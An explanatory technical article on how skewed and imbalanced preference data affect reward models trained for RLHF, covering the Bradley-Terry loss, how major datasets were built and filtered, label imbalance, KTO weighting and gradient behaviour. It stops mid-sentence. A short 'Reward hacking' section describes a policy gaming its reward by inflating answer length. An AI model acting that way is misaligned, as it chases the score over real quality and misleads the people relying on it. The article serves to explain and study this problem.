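# How class imbalance and skewed preference data affect reward models for language models

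## Reward models, preference pairs and what imbalance means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, not to answer helpfully or decline dangerous requests. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can compare two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to such comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The comparisons are rarely an even sample of the judgements the reward model must later make. People somewhat loosely call this unevenness class imbalance in preference data.

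### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Typically a language model generates both responses and an annotator picks the better one. The annotator may be a person, but *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference data often rely on the judgments of other language models. Sometimes a short program can choose instead. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. Developers sample one response with the lowercase instruction and one without it, and a program checks which of them complies. Lambert favours comparisons in general because judging is far easier than writing, so a rater can often pick the better of two answers long before they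 could write either.

A reward model is usually an existing language model with an added linear layer, which turns the model's final hidden state at the last token into a single score $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this standard design.

To connect scores with labels, the field borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$:

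$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for a preference pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the reward gap and $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the sigmoid function. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05.

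Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same probability of 0.73. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that preference probabilities don't change when any amount that depends only on the prompt is added to the scores. So a score of 2.0 can't be interpreted by itself. The labels are also only relative. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that both responses in a pair may be partly wrong, and the chosen one only slightly less so.

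*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing language models. The site had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating the strength of each. In a typical preference dataset, by contrast, each response appears in exactly one comparison. That is too few to estimate its score from its own wins, so the reward model has to rely on features that the response shares with others. This is how a reward model can score text that no one has labelled. It is also why the mix of pairs matters so much, because the model bases its scores on whatever features went along with winning in the dataset.

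### What developers do with the score

The simplest use is best-of-N: sample N responses, score them all, keep the highest. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model, which in this role is the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

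$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started as, and the KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Zhao gives the statistical reason for paying it: near the starting model, the responses resemble those in the training pairs, and the scores are more likely to be right.

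Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the policy's log-probabilities, taken relative to the starting model's. It trains on the same pairs, so a skewed dataset is a problem for DPO as well.

### Why "class imbalance" is an awkward name

In ordinary classification, imbalance means that some classes have far more examples than others. If 95 of every 100 scans in a training set show healthy tissue, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is right 95% of the time but never detects unhealthy tissue. Researchers have applied remedies for this problem to reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tests several losses, including focal loss, which it describes as an image-classification method that counters class imbalance by emphasising hard examples. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) adapts the same idea to "the imbalance between easy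 and difficult samples" in preference data, which is an imbalance of difficulty rather than class.

"Chosen" and "rejected" are not classes in the relevant sense either, because every pair contains one of each. There is no majority class to predict, and a network that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair. The order of the responses doesn't affect the loss either. Take the pair with scores 2.0 and 1.0, and call the responses A and B. A developer can store it as (A, B) with the label "first", or as (B, A) with the label "second". The loss uses the chosen score minus the rejected score, so it is 0.31 in both cases. Sun and colleagues call this property antisymmetry. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the difference in reward, so a probability of 0.73 for A over B is a probability of 0.27 for B over A. Swapping the responses in half the pairs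 is a sensible precaution for a classifier that takes both responses side by side, but it has no effect here.

### The imbalances that do occur

Class imbalance in the strict sense returns when people label items one at a time. A product with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons might collect nine approvals for every complaint. The best-documented case is that of process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions with a label on every step, are correct. Only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, since one bad step spoils a solution. With most steps labelled correct, training on each label separately favours a guess of "correct". One model they compared, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only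 31% of incorrect ones. Another, GenPRM-7B, accepted only 52% of correct steps but caught 74% of incorrect ones, so label counts can't be the whole explanation.

As part of their answer, they regrouped the steps into pairs that continue the same partial solution and trained on those pairs with a pairwise loss. In a simulation with two identical networks and the same matched pairs, the pairwise loss gave higher accuracy than the pointwise loss where the two scores were close. Matched pairs are balanced by construction, so this result is evidence for comparing items but provides little evidence about the effect of balancing them.

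Moving to pairs removes that problem and leaves four others.

InternLM2's developers were referring to imbalance in difficulty. A pair is easy if the current reward model ranks it correctly with a large reward gap. If most rejected responses in a dataset are off-topic or break off mid-sentence, nearly every pair will be easy after a little training. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the pair, so a pair that is hard early in training can become easy later. Easy pairs contribute less to training as their reward gap grows, because the gradient of the loss shrinks.

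Features can also be imbalanced with respect to the label. If the longer response won in 70 of every 100 pairs, a network that always preferred the longer response would rank 70% of them correctly. Length would then be a shortcut feature, a surface property that predicts the label without being what makes a response good. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) stresses that such cues "genuinely predict the chosen response" in the training distribution, so a network that learns them is correctly minimising its loss. The problem is that the label records which response won but not which quality decided it, so the network has to infer the reason from patterns across similar pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity.

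Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four explicit measurements (length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84. Those measurements may capture something real about helpfulness and safety, but a dataset full of shortcuts would produce the same improvement.

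Nearly any dataset that merges several sources covers some subjects much more than others. If it has forty chat pairs for each pair about code, the reward model gets little training in spotting bugs. Training on chat may not transfer, because "better" can mean a polite refusal in one domain and a correct loop condition in another. *ToolRM* (2025), which concerns reward models for tool use, addresses this by grouping candidate pairs by source and by strength of preference, which it divides into ten bins. It takes every pair from the smallest group, then fills the remaining places as evenly as possible from the others. Single prompts can also be over-represented. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that OpenAI averaged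 the loss within each prompt because prompts with more responses would otherwise have dominated.

Preference pairs can also be imbalanced by quality level. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades individual responses as good, normal or bad, which makes it possible to count good-good pairs separately from good-bad ones. A dataset with thousands of good-bad pairs and only a handful of good-good pairs contains almost no information about which of two excellent answers is better. The paper also uses the grades to give each pair a labelled margin, which is 1 for two responses of the same grade, 3 for neighbouring grades and 10 for good against bad. This margin comes from the data and can differ greatly from the reward gap, which is the difference between the scores the model gives the two responses.

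### Hard pairs and near-ties

One possible reason a reward model gives two responses nearly the same score is that the pair is hard, meaning that it has a right answer the model can't yet identify. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two coding solutions that look almost identical, although one contains a logical error that makes it entirely wrong. The paper compares them with a safety pair in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. The right answer is equally clear in both pairs, but the model has trouble only with the coding pair.

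The pair may instead be a near-tie, where the responses are about equally good and the label is close to a coin flip. Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two leading models of early 2025, and asks which is better, though there may be no answer.

When competent raters agree on a hard pair, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens in favor of the better response. When raters split evenly on a near-tie, the average loss is lowest at a gap of zero. A model that scores both responses in each pair equally therefore has a good deal to learn from the two programs but nothing more to learn from the two poems.

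Near-ties are probably common. Sun and colleagues calculated how often annotators would label pairs correctly if the quality of responses to a prompt were normally distributed and errors became more likely as the two responses got closer in quality. Accuracy depends on the annotator's squared precision multiplied by the variance in quality. It is 67.5% when that product is 1, 77.8% when it is 4, and 84.3% when it is 10. These figures are calculated from assumptions, not measured, but they show a tradeoff, since sampling more varied responses makes labels more accurate but also makes the pairs easier.

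Collection methods can hide near-ties. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, on which raters may answer "about the same", with the eight-point scale used for Anthropic's early Claude models, which had no midpoint and forced a choice. The dataset then records a forced choice between equally good responses like any other preference. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) describes leaving out pairs with equal or near-equal preferences because they introduce ambiguity. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions a variant of the standard procedure that keeps such pairs under a third label. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives a reason to keep them, finding that the plain Bradley-Terry loss often leaves tied pairs with sizeable reward gaps, while a version with an explicit tie outcome holds those gaps near zero.

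Any method that selects pairs with small reward gaps will collect both hard pairs and near-ties. Xie and colleagues argue that in well-curated datasets, a small gap often marks a meaningful distinction that the model has missed, but this argument depends heavily on good curation. Some labels are also wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is false. If a reward model ranks such a pair correctly, the wrong label makes the pair look misranked, and extra training on it does harm.

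### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward while true quality stalls or falls. In Zhao's example, annotators prefer detailed answers to terse ones because the terse answers leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns to treat length as a predictor of preference. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards longer and longer answers, which keep gaining reward after the extra words have stopped improving them.

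Every annotator in this example judged correctly, and the reward model may rank held-out pairs from the same dataset very well, because longer answers tend to win there too. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for this sort of reason. Developers train the reward model to predict preferences, but their goal is a better policy.

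## How preference datasets become skewed

The mix of pairs in a dataset depends largely on where the responses come from and who or what chooses between them. Two samples from one model tend to be similar, so a person comparing them often finds it hard to choose. The best and worst of five samples usually differ much more. Developers then discard some pairs, which changes the mix again.

### Human choices between two samples

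Anthropic built HH-RLHF by showing crowdworkers two model-generated responses to a prompt and asking which was better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and collected separate comparisons for each. For the harmlessness set, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), workers wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, a practice known as red teaming. A reward model that uses this data is trained on many attacks, but probably on few innocent questions that only sound dangerous.

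When one model writes both responses, the differences are often small. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes data sampled this way and finds that most pairs show only a weak preference. Some labels are ambiguous and others are wrong.

To collect preference data for its Llama 2 chat models, Meta had annotators write a prompt, compare responses from two variants of the model, and grade how strongly they preferred their choice on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023). Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the chat models improved, annotators increasingly had to choose between two responses of equally high quality. The share of pairs in the weakest grade rose sharply, and the share in the strongest grade fell.

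Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly in its own domain.

| Annotators' grade | Helpfulness pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All pairs | 63.2 | 64.5 |

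Reward model accuracy falls almost to chance in the weakest preference grade. Annotators also agreed less often on similar responses than on distinct ones, so no reward model could have recovered all of the lost accuracy.

The last row implies that at least 56% of the safety pairs in the test set were in the two weakest grades. The top two grades would have their largest possible share if every pair in them was "better" (76.3% correct) and every other pair was "negligibly better" (55.3%). To reach the average of 64.5%, they would then make up $(64.5-55.3)/(76.3-55.3) = 44\%$ of the pairs. The share of weak preferences is probably higher in the full dataset, because they were most common in the later batches, which the test set underweights. Meta held out 1,000 examples from every batch, although the first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356.

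*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that standard preference collection records which response won, but not by how much. The loss therefore treats a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. The paper tries to infer the strength of each preference from indirect signs such as annotators' response time, because people often answer faster when their preference is stronger.

### Ties and discarded pairs

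For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to judge each pair of responses. Annotators could call either response slightly better, better or much better, but they couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings and make people look closely at small differences. The researchers then averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number.

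Averaging the annotators' ratings still produced ties. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero, and 22% of the pairs were tied in this way. Another 33% showed a slight preference and 45% a stronger one. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have favoured whatever they read last. Labels that annotators chose because of position are still wrong, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on position.

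Annotators who must choose one response also need a way to break real ties. The instructions told them to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise equal, so the labels of the closest pairs reflect length, a surface feature.

The researchers discarded the 22% that averaged to zero. They had already removed 10% of the original tasks because even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart. For instance, the three closest of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. About 57% of the remaining 7,118 pairs showed a clear preference and 43% a slight one.

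They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings. Dropping outlying ratings and widely split pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic, since the filtering removes disagreements. The last figure describes the remaining pairs well, but it doesn't measure how reliably people can judge an arbitrary pair.

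Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid. One example prompt was a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The responses were 8pm and 10pm, but the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on the season. Wang and colleagues excluded such votes, so comparisons between two very bad answers are scarcer in the dataset than in the samples. A policy may still produce two bad answers, and the reward model will have to score them.

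Meta filtered its safety data differently. It excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed that people would also find the safer response better. This may remove many mistakes, but it also removes any case where an annotator had a good reason to prefer the unsafe response.

### Pairs built from scores

A cheaper method is to have a model score several responses and build pairs from the scores. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt, seeing all four together for the detailed ratings so that it would apply the same standard to each. The usual conversion to pairs, as Wang and colleagues describe it, takes the response with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Four responses could form six pairs, so five go unused. The second-best response, which is the most likely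 to give a close comparison between two good answers, is the rejected response in only a third of the pairs.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses in the Magpie datasets, which supply most of the pairs in *Skywork-Reward*. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, so the pairs omit the three in between.

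If scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The best of four responses and a random one of the other three differ by 1.37, and the best and worst of five differ by 2.33, about twice as much as a random pair. Real scores may not be normally distributed, and five excellent answers to an easy question may still have similar scores. *Skywork-Reward* reports that the method captured a range of score differences but doesn't claim it is the best way to choose pairs.

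A scorer's mistakes are also concentrated among its extreme scores. A response can score highest because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and choosing the top-scoring response selects for both. ArmoRM often gave higher scores to responses from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters than to responses from two models with 70 billion. The Skywork developers suspected a bias in ArmoRM and manually lowered the scores, by 0.1 for the smallest model and 0.05 for one of the larger ones. This changed which prompts they selected, but it couldn't correct the label within a pair, because the same model had written both responses and their scores fell equally.

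Developers can also create preference pairs without a scorer by sampling one response from a strong model and one from a weak model, then labeling the strong model's response as chosen. Anything that distinguishes the two models, including tone and layout, will then predict the label. Some labels will also be wrong, because weak models sometimes give the better answer.

Results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with a chosen and a rejected response for each, suggest that pairs of good and bad responses are easy to rank. Wang and colleagues describe its Chat category as comparing good responses with bad ones, and Chat-Hard as comparing great responses with good ones. In *Skywork-Reward*'s results, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 700,000 public preference pairs, ranked 98.0% of the Chat pairs correctly but only 67.3% of the Chat-Hard pairs. A Gemma model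 more than three times the size scored 97.5% and 71.7%. The prompts in the two categories also differ, so response quality may not explain the whole gap.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), who introduced ToolRM in *One Model to Critique Them All*, also sampled from stronger and weaker models but ignored which model wrote each response when labelling them. They scored each response against a known correct set of tool calls. For example, a single call with three of its four arguments right would score 0.75. They discarded prompts on which every response scored 1, since these offered nothing to compare, and prompts on which none scored 1, since the prompt or the reference answer was probably faulty. Discarding the latter may also have removed some tasks that were too difficult for all five models.

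### Refusal against compliance

Developers often build safety preference pairs by applying a rule. WildGuardMix is a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, most of them with several responses that refuse and several that comply. The Skywork developers labelled the refusal as chosen when the prompt was harmful, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb, and the compliant response as chosen when the prompt was harmless, such as a request for instructions to make a cake.

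If every prompt were harmful, a reward model could rank every pair correctly by recognising phrases such as "I can't help with that". Because the dataset also includes harmless prompts, the model has to use the prompt to rank them all correctly. However, the dataset has no pairs of two refusals, one curt and one that points to help, or of two compliant answers of different quality.

An early Skywork reward model, trained only on the other datasets, already ranked most of the pairs with straightforward prompts correctly, so the developers left those pairs out. They kept the pairs with adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look suspicious and are hard for people to classify at a glance. Training on all of these adversarial pairs damaged the model's general judgement more than it improved safety, so the developers included only those that the previous version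 already ranked correctly. This left 6,709 pairs from a training set of 87,000 examples.

Meta's safety data look very different because annotators compared whatever the chat models produced. The chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe in only 18% of the pairs. Both responses were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. The safety reward model ranked 94.3% of the safe-against-unsafe pairs correctly, compared with 56.9% when both responses were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. A dataset that only paired refusals with compliant answers would contain only the kind of pair that the model ranked most accurately.

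### The mix of subjects

The first Skywork-Reward dataset has 81,973 pairs, and 59,539 of them (73%) come from Magpie. Of the Magpie pairs, 49.8% are about mathematics, 13.8% about coding and 13.2% about finding information. Creative writing accounts for 1.3% and role-playing for 0.6%. There are about 37 mathematics pairs for each creative-writing pair.

The developers chose much of this imbalance. They selected the top 30% of Magpie's mathematics and coding pairs by average score, but only the top 10% of everything else, because they wanted to concentrate on abilities that RLHF is meant to improve. That is reasonable for a reward model that will mostly score mathematics and code, but it leaves only 794 pairs from which the model can learn what makes a story good.

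Most of the preference labels also come from one source. ArmoRM's scores determined the preferred response in all the Magpie pairs, which make up 73% of the dataset. GPT-4 labeled another 10%, and people labeled the remaining 17%. A reward model trained on this dataset will probably learn to give high scores to the same kinds of responses that ArmoRM does.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) spreads its samples across domains more deliberately. Of its 40,476 human-annotated samples, 46.0% are general, 21.9% concern code, 19.9% are multilingual and 12.2% cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Specialists annotated the last three groups. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is much larger, with 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated.

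A large dataset can still be skewed. Meta supplemented its own comparisons with about 1.5 million public ones, 69% of which came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Meta's results also suggest that training in one domain transfers poorly to another. On helpfulness pairs that annotators graded "significantly better", the helpfulness reward model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety reward model 64.6%. When Meta made 10% of the safety model's training mix helpfulness data, accuracy improved particularly on pairs in which both responses were safe. That fits the figures above, since choosing between two safe responses requires a criterion other than safety.

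### Do easy pairs dominate?

Researchers who select for difficulty, such as Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, treat pairs with a small reward gap as the most informative. The evidence suggests that easy pairs make up most of a preference dataset for some ways of making pairs but not for others.

It holds best when the method guarantees a contrast between the two responses. The Chat results on RewardBench, the straightforward refusal pairs and Meta's safe-against-unsafe pairs all point to accuracy well above 90%. Best-against-worst pairs should also tend to be easy to rank, though the calculation above covers only the difference in scores, not how easily a trained reward model can rank the pair. The model can still have difficulty recognising the better response when the judge rates it much higher. Meta's reward model misranked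 nearly one in five helpfulness pairs even when one response was graded "significantly better".

The claim does not hold for much of the data in which people compare samples from similar models. After training, Meta's reward models misranked more than a third of all held-out pairs. A pair is easy only if it is ranked correctly and with a large reward gap, so fewer than 65% of those pairs could be easy.

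HH-RLHF is the clearest public example. Oprea and Bâra trained ten models on it and attribute the models' low scores to subtle differences between the responses and to disagreement among annotators, some of whom favoured strict refusals while others preferred a helpful redirection. Weak models could also produce low scores, but other results suggest that the data is responsible. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60% on Chat-Hard. The same model scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, although HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs and HH-RLHF has more than 160,000.

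Part of this noise comes from the question annotators must answer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Suppose every pair had a right answer and each worker independently found it with the same probability $a$. Two workers would agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, so 61.65% agreement would mean that each worker was right about 74% of the time. No reward model could then match more than about 74% of such labels, even if it always chose the right answer.

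Cleaning can shift a dataset from mostly close pairs toward mostly clear preferences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, removing ties turned pairs with a clear preference from a minority into a majority. The cleaned labels are more reliable, but fewer of the remaining pairs are close. As models improve, datasets tend to shift the other way. Meta's later batches had more pairs in which both responses were good. Reward models most need training data of this kind, but annotators found these pairs the hardest to label.

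### Responses rated one at a time

Thumbs-up ratings can outnumber thumbs-down ratings, or the reverse, but *KTO* (2024) describes this kind of feedback as cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preferences.

Let $p$ be the share of positive ratings. Let $f_+(x,y)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $x$ and response $y$ from the positive examples, and $f_-(x,y)$ the probability of drawing them from the negative ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response is good:

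$$P(\text{good}\mid x,y)=\frac{p\,f_+(x,y)}{p\,f_+(x,y)+(1-p)\,f_-(x,y)}$$

Dividing this by the probability that the response is bad, and taking the logarithm, gives the logit:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x,y)}=\log\frac{f_+(x,y)}{f_-(x,y)}+\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With enough data and capacity, a classifier trained on the ratings with cross-entropy loss approaches this logit. The first term is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the response is of good examples than of bad ones. The second is a constant that depends only on the balance of the labels. It is zero when there are equal numbers of positive and negative ratings, and $\log 19 \approx 2.94$ when 95% of the ratings are positive.

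The constant cancels when a developer compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$\text{logit}(x,y_1)-\text{logit}(x,y_2)=\log\frac{f_+(x,y_1)}{f_-(x,y_1)}-\log\frac{f_+(x,y_2)}{f_-(x,y_2)}$$

Because every response gains 2.94, best-of-N would keep the same response, and reinforcement learning with the objective given earlier has the same best policy.

Label imbalance can change which responses pass a fixed threshold. Suppose a response is five times as typical of bad examples as of good ones. With balanced labels, its probability of being good would be 1/6, or 0.17. With 95% positive labels, it is 0.79, so a filter that accepts anything above 0.5 will let the response through. The 0.79 is correct as long as 95% of the responses being filtered are good. If the classifier is then used on a model whose responses are good only half the time, its log-odds scores will be 2.94 too high. A developer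 who knows the new share of good responses can subtract the difference, but developers often don't.

Pairwise training doesn't supply a threshold either, since the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when the same amount is added to both scores. In *Llama 2*, a safety reward model trained without a separate safety loss caught 73.0% of unsafe responses at a fixed threshold. Adding that loss, which trains the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, raised this to 90.4%, while accuracy on pairs of one safe and one unsafe response rose only from 93.0% to 94.3%. The model had already ranked nearly all of these pairs correctly, so most of the improvement probably came from where the scores fell relative to the threshold. Catching more unsafe responses doesn't by itself show that the filter is better, because a model that scores everything lower will also catch more of them.

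Correcting the constant does not fix the shortage of negative examples. In 10,000 ratings that are 95% positive, only 500 responses are bad. If a developer tested whether a feature found in a fifth of the responses is more common among good ones, the standard error of the log odds ratio would be about 0.11, compared with 0.05 if the labels were evenly split. The shortage is worst for rare types of error. One that makes up 2% of the bad responses would appear only ten times.

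Even with balanced labels, training on single ratings is not equivalent to training on pairs. *Skywork-Reward* tested a loss that treated every chosen response as a positive example and every rejected one as a negative, so exactly half of the labels were positive. The average RewardBench score was 87.6, against 93.8 for the Bradley-Terry loss, and the Chat score fell from 95.8 to 74.9. A likely reason is that the rejected answer to one prompt may be better than the chosen answer to another, and a loss on single responses still pushes the better answer's score down and the worse answer's score up. On safety, where a response can often be judged without comparing it to another, the same loss did slightly better than Bradley-Terry, scoring 94.0 against 92.0.

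Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO, is a way to train a policy on single ratings without a reward model. It borrows from the two psychologists' account of how people value gains and losses. Let $s(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ measure how much more likely the policy has become to give a response than the model it started as. KTO assigns each response the value

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(s(x,y)-z_0)) & \text{if the response is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-s(x,y))) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

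and trains the policy to increase the average value. Here $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off. Desirable responses gain value as they become more likely and undesirable ones as they become less likely. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ determine how much each kind counts.

For $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, the latest version of *KTO* recommends

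$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U=1$, $\lambda_D$ falls between 10 and 15. If 95% of the data are desirable and $\lambda_D=1$, $\lambda_U$ falls between about 12.7 and 19, and the undesirable examples carry 40% to 50% of the total weight. The range favours desirable examples because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, the paper suggests that a ratio of total desirable to undesirable weight below 1 may work better.

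The paper tested the weights by discarding 90% of the desirable examples and raising $\lambda_D$ to 13.33. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters still did better than one trained with DPO on the full pairs. This is good evidence that KTO tolerates a heavy imbalance, but the test made desirable examples scarce, whereas in thumbs-up data the complaints may be scarce. Scores can also vary considerably within the recommended range. In another test, with equal numbers of both kinds and $\lambda_U=1$, raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33, which is still within the range, lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 45.4 and raised the score on a coding benchmark from 30.9 to 32.8.

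Imbalance can also affect judges that give graded scores. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues trained a judge to predict a score between 0 and 1 for a single response. The judge learned to copy the distribution of scores in its training set instead of analysing the responses, and it did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. If most training scores are high, a judge can do fairly well by guessing high. They switched to asking the judge which of two responses was better and swapped the order in a random half of the queries, so always choosing the first response would be right only about half the time.

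## How the training loss treats easy and hard pairs

At each training step, the optimiser averages the gradients of the preference pairs in a batch and moves the reward model's weights slightly against the average. Pairs with larger gradients move the weights more. Easy and hard pairs can have gradients of very different sizes, so what a model learns from a dataset depends on those sizes as well as on the number of pairs of each kind.

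### The gradient for one pair

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and the derivative of $\log\sigma(d)$ with respect to $d$ is $1-\sigma(d)$. Writing $\theta$ for all the weights of the network, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,[-\log\sigma(d)] = -(1-\sigma(d))\,\nabla_\theta d$$

The size of this gradient is a product of two factors:

$$(1-\sigma(d))\;\cdot\;\|\nabla_\theta d\|$$

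The first factor is the prediction error, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong response winning. The second is the model's sensitivity to the pair, or how much the reward gap changes when the weights change slightly.

The prediction error is 0.95 at a gap of −3, 0.50 at zero, 0.047 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. If two pairs have the same sensitivity, a pair the model misranks by 3 has a gradient 20 times as large as one it ranks correctly by 3. So the plain loss already gives hard pairs more weight, and focal losses only make the error of easy pairs shrink faster.

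Easy pairs can still dominate training if there are enough of them. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 pairs that the model will soon find easy and 1,000 that it will find hard, and assume for now that the model is equally sensitive to all of them. At the start of training, the score layer is new and every gap is near zero, so every pair has an error of about 0.5. The errors add up to about 4,500 for the easy pairs and 500 for the hard ones, so nine-tenths of the push on the weights comes from pairs the model would have learned quickly anyway. If the hard pairs stay at a gap of zero, the easy pairs contribute more to the total error until their gap reaches 2.83.

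That early phase can be a substantial part of training because training is short. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) cites OpenAI's observation that a reward model's loss on held-out pairs can get worse after one pass through the data, so developers often stop there. One pass through 80,000 pairs in batches of 256 is only about 313 updates.

During those updates the model learns whatever features separate the easy pairs, which may not be the features that decide hard ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that when a reward model was trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences, its training loss quickly fell to zero and it learned surface patterns. That training set had no hard pairs to correct those patterns. Hard pairs do correct them in a mixed dataset, but how strongly depends on the second factor, the sensitivity.

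### Sensitivity and representation distance

Xie and colleagues worked out what determines the sensitivity in a standard reward model, where a linear layer turns the network's final vector $h$ into a score. With $w$ for the weights of that layer and $b$ for a constant, the score is $r = w\cdot h + b$ and the reward gap is

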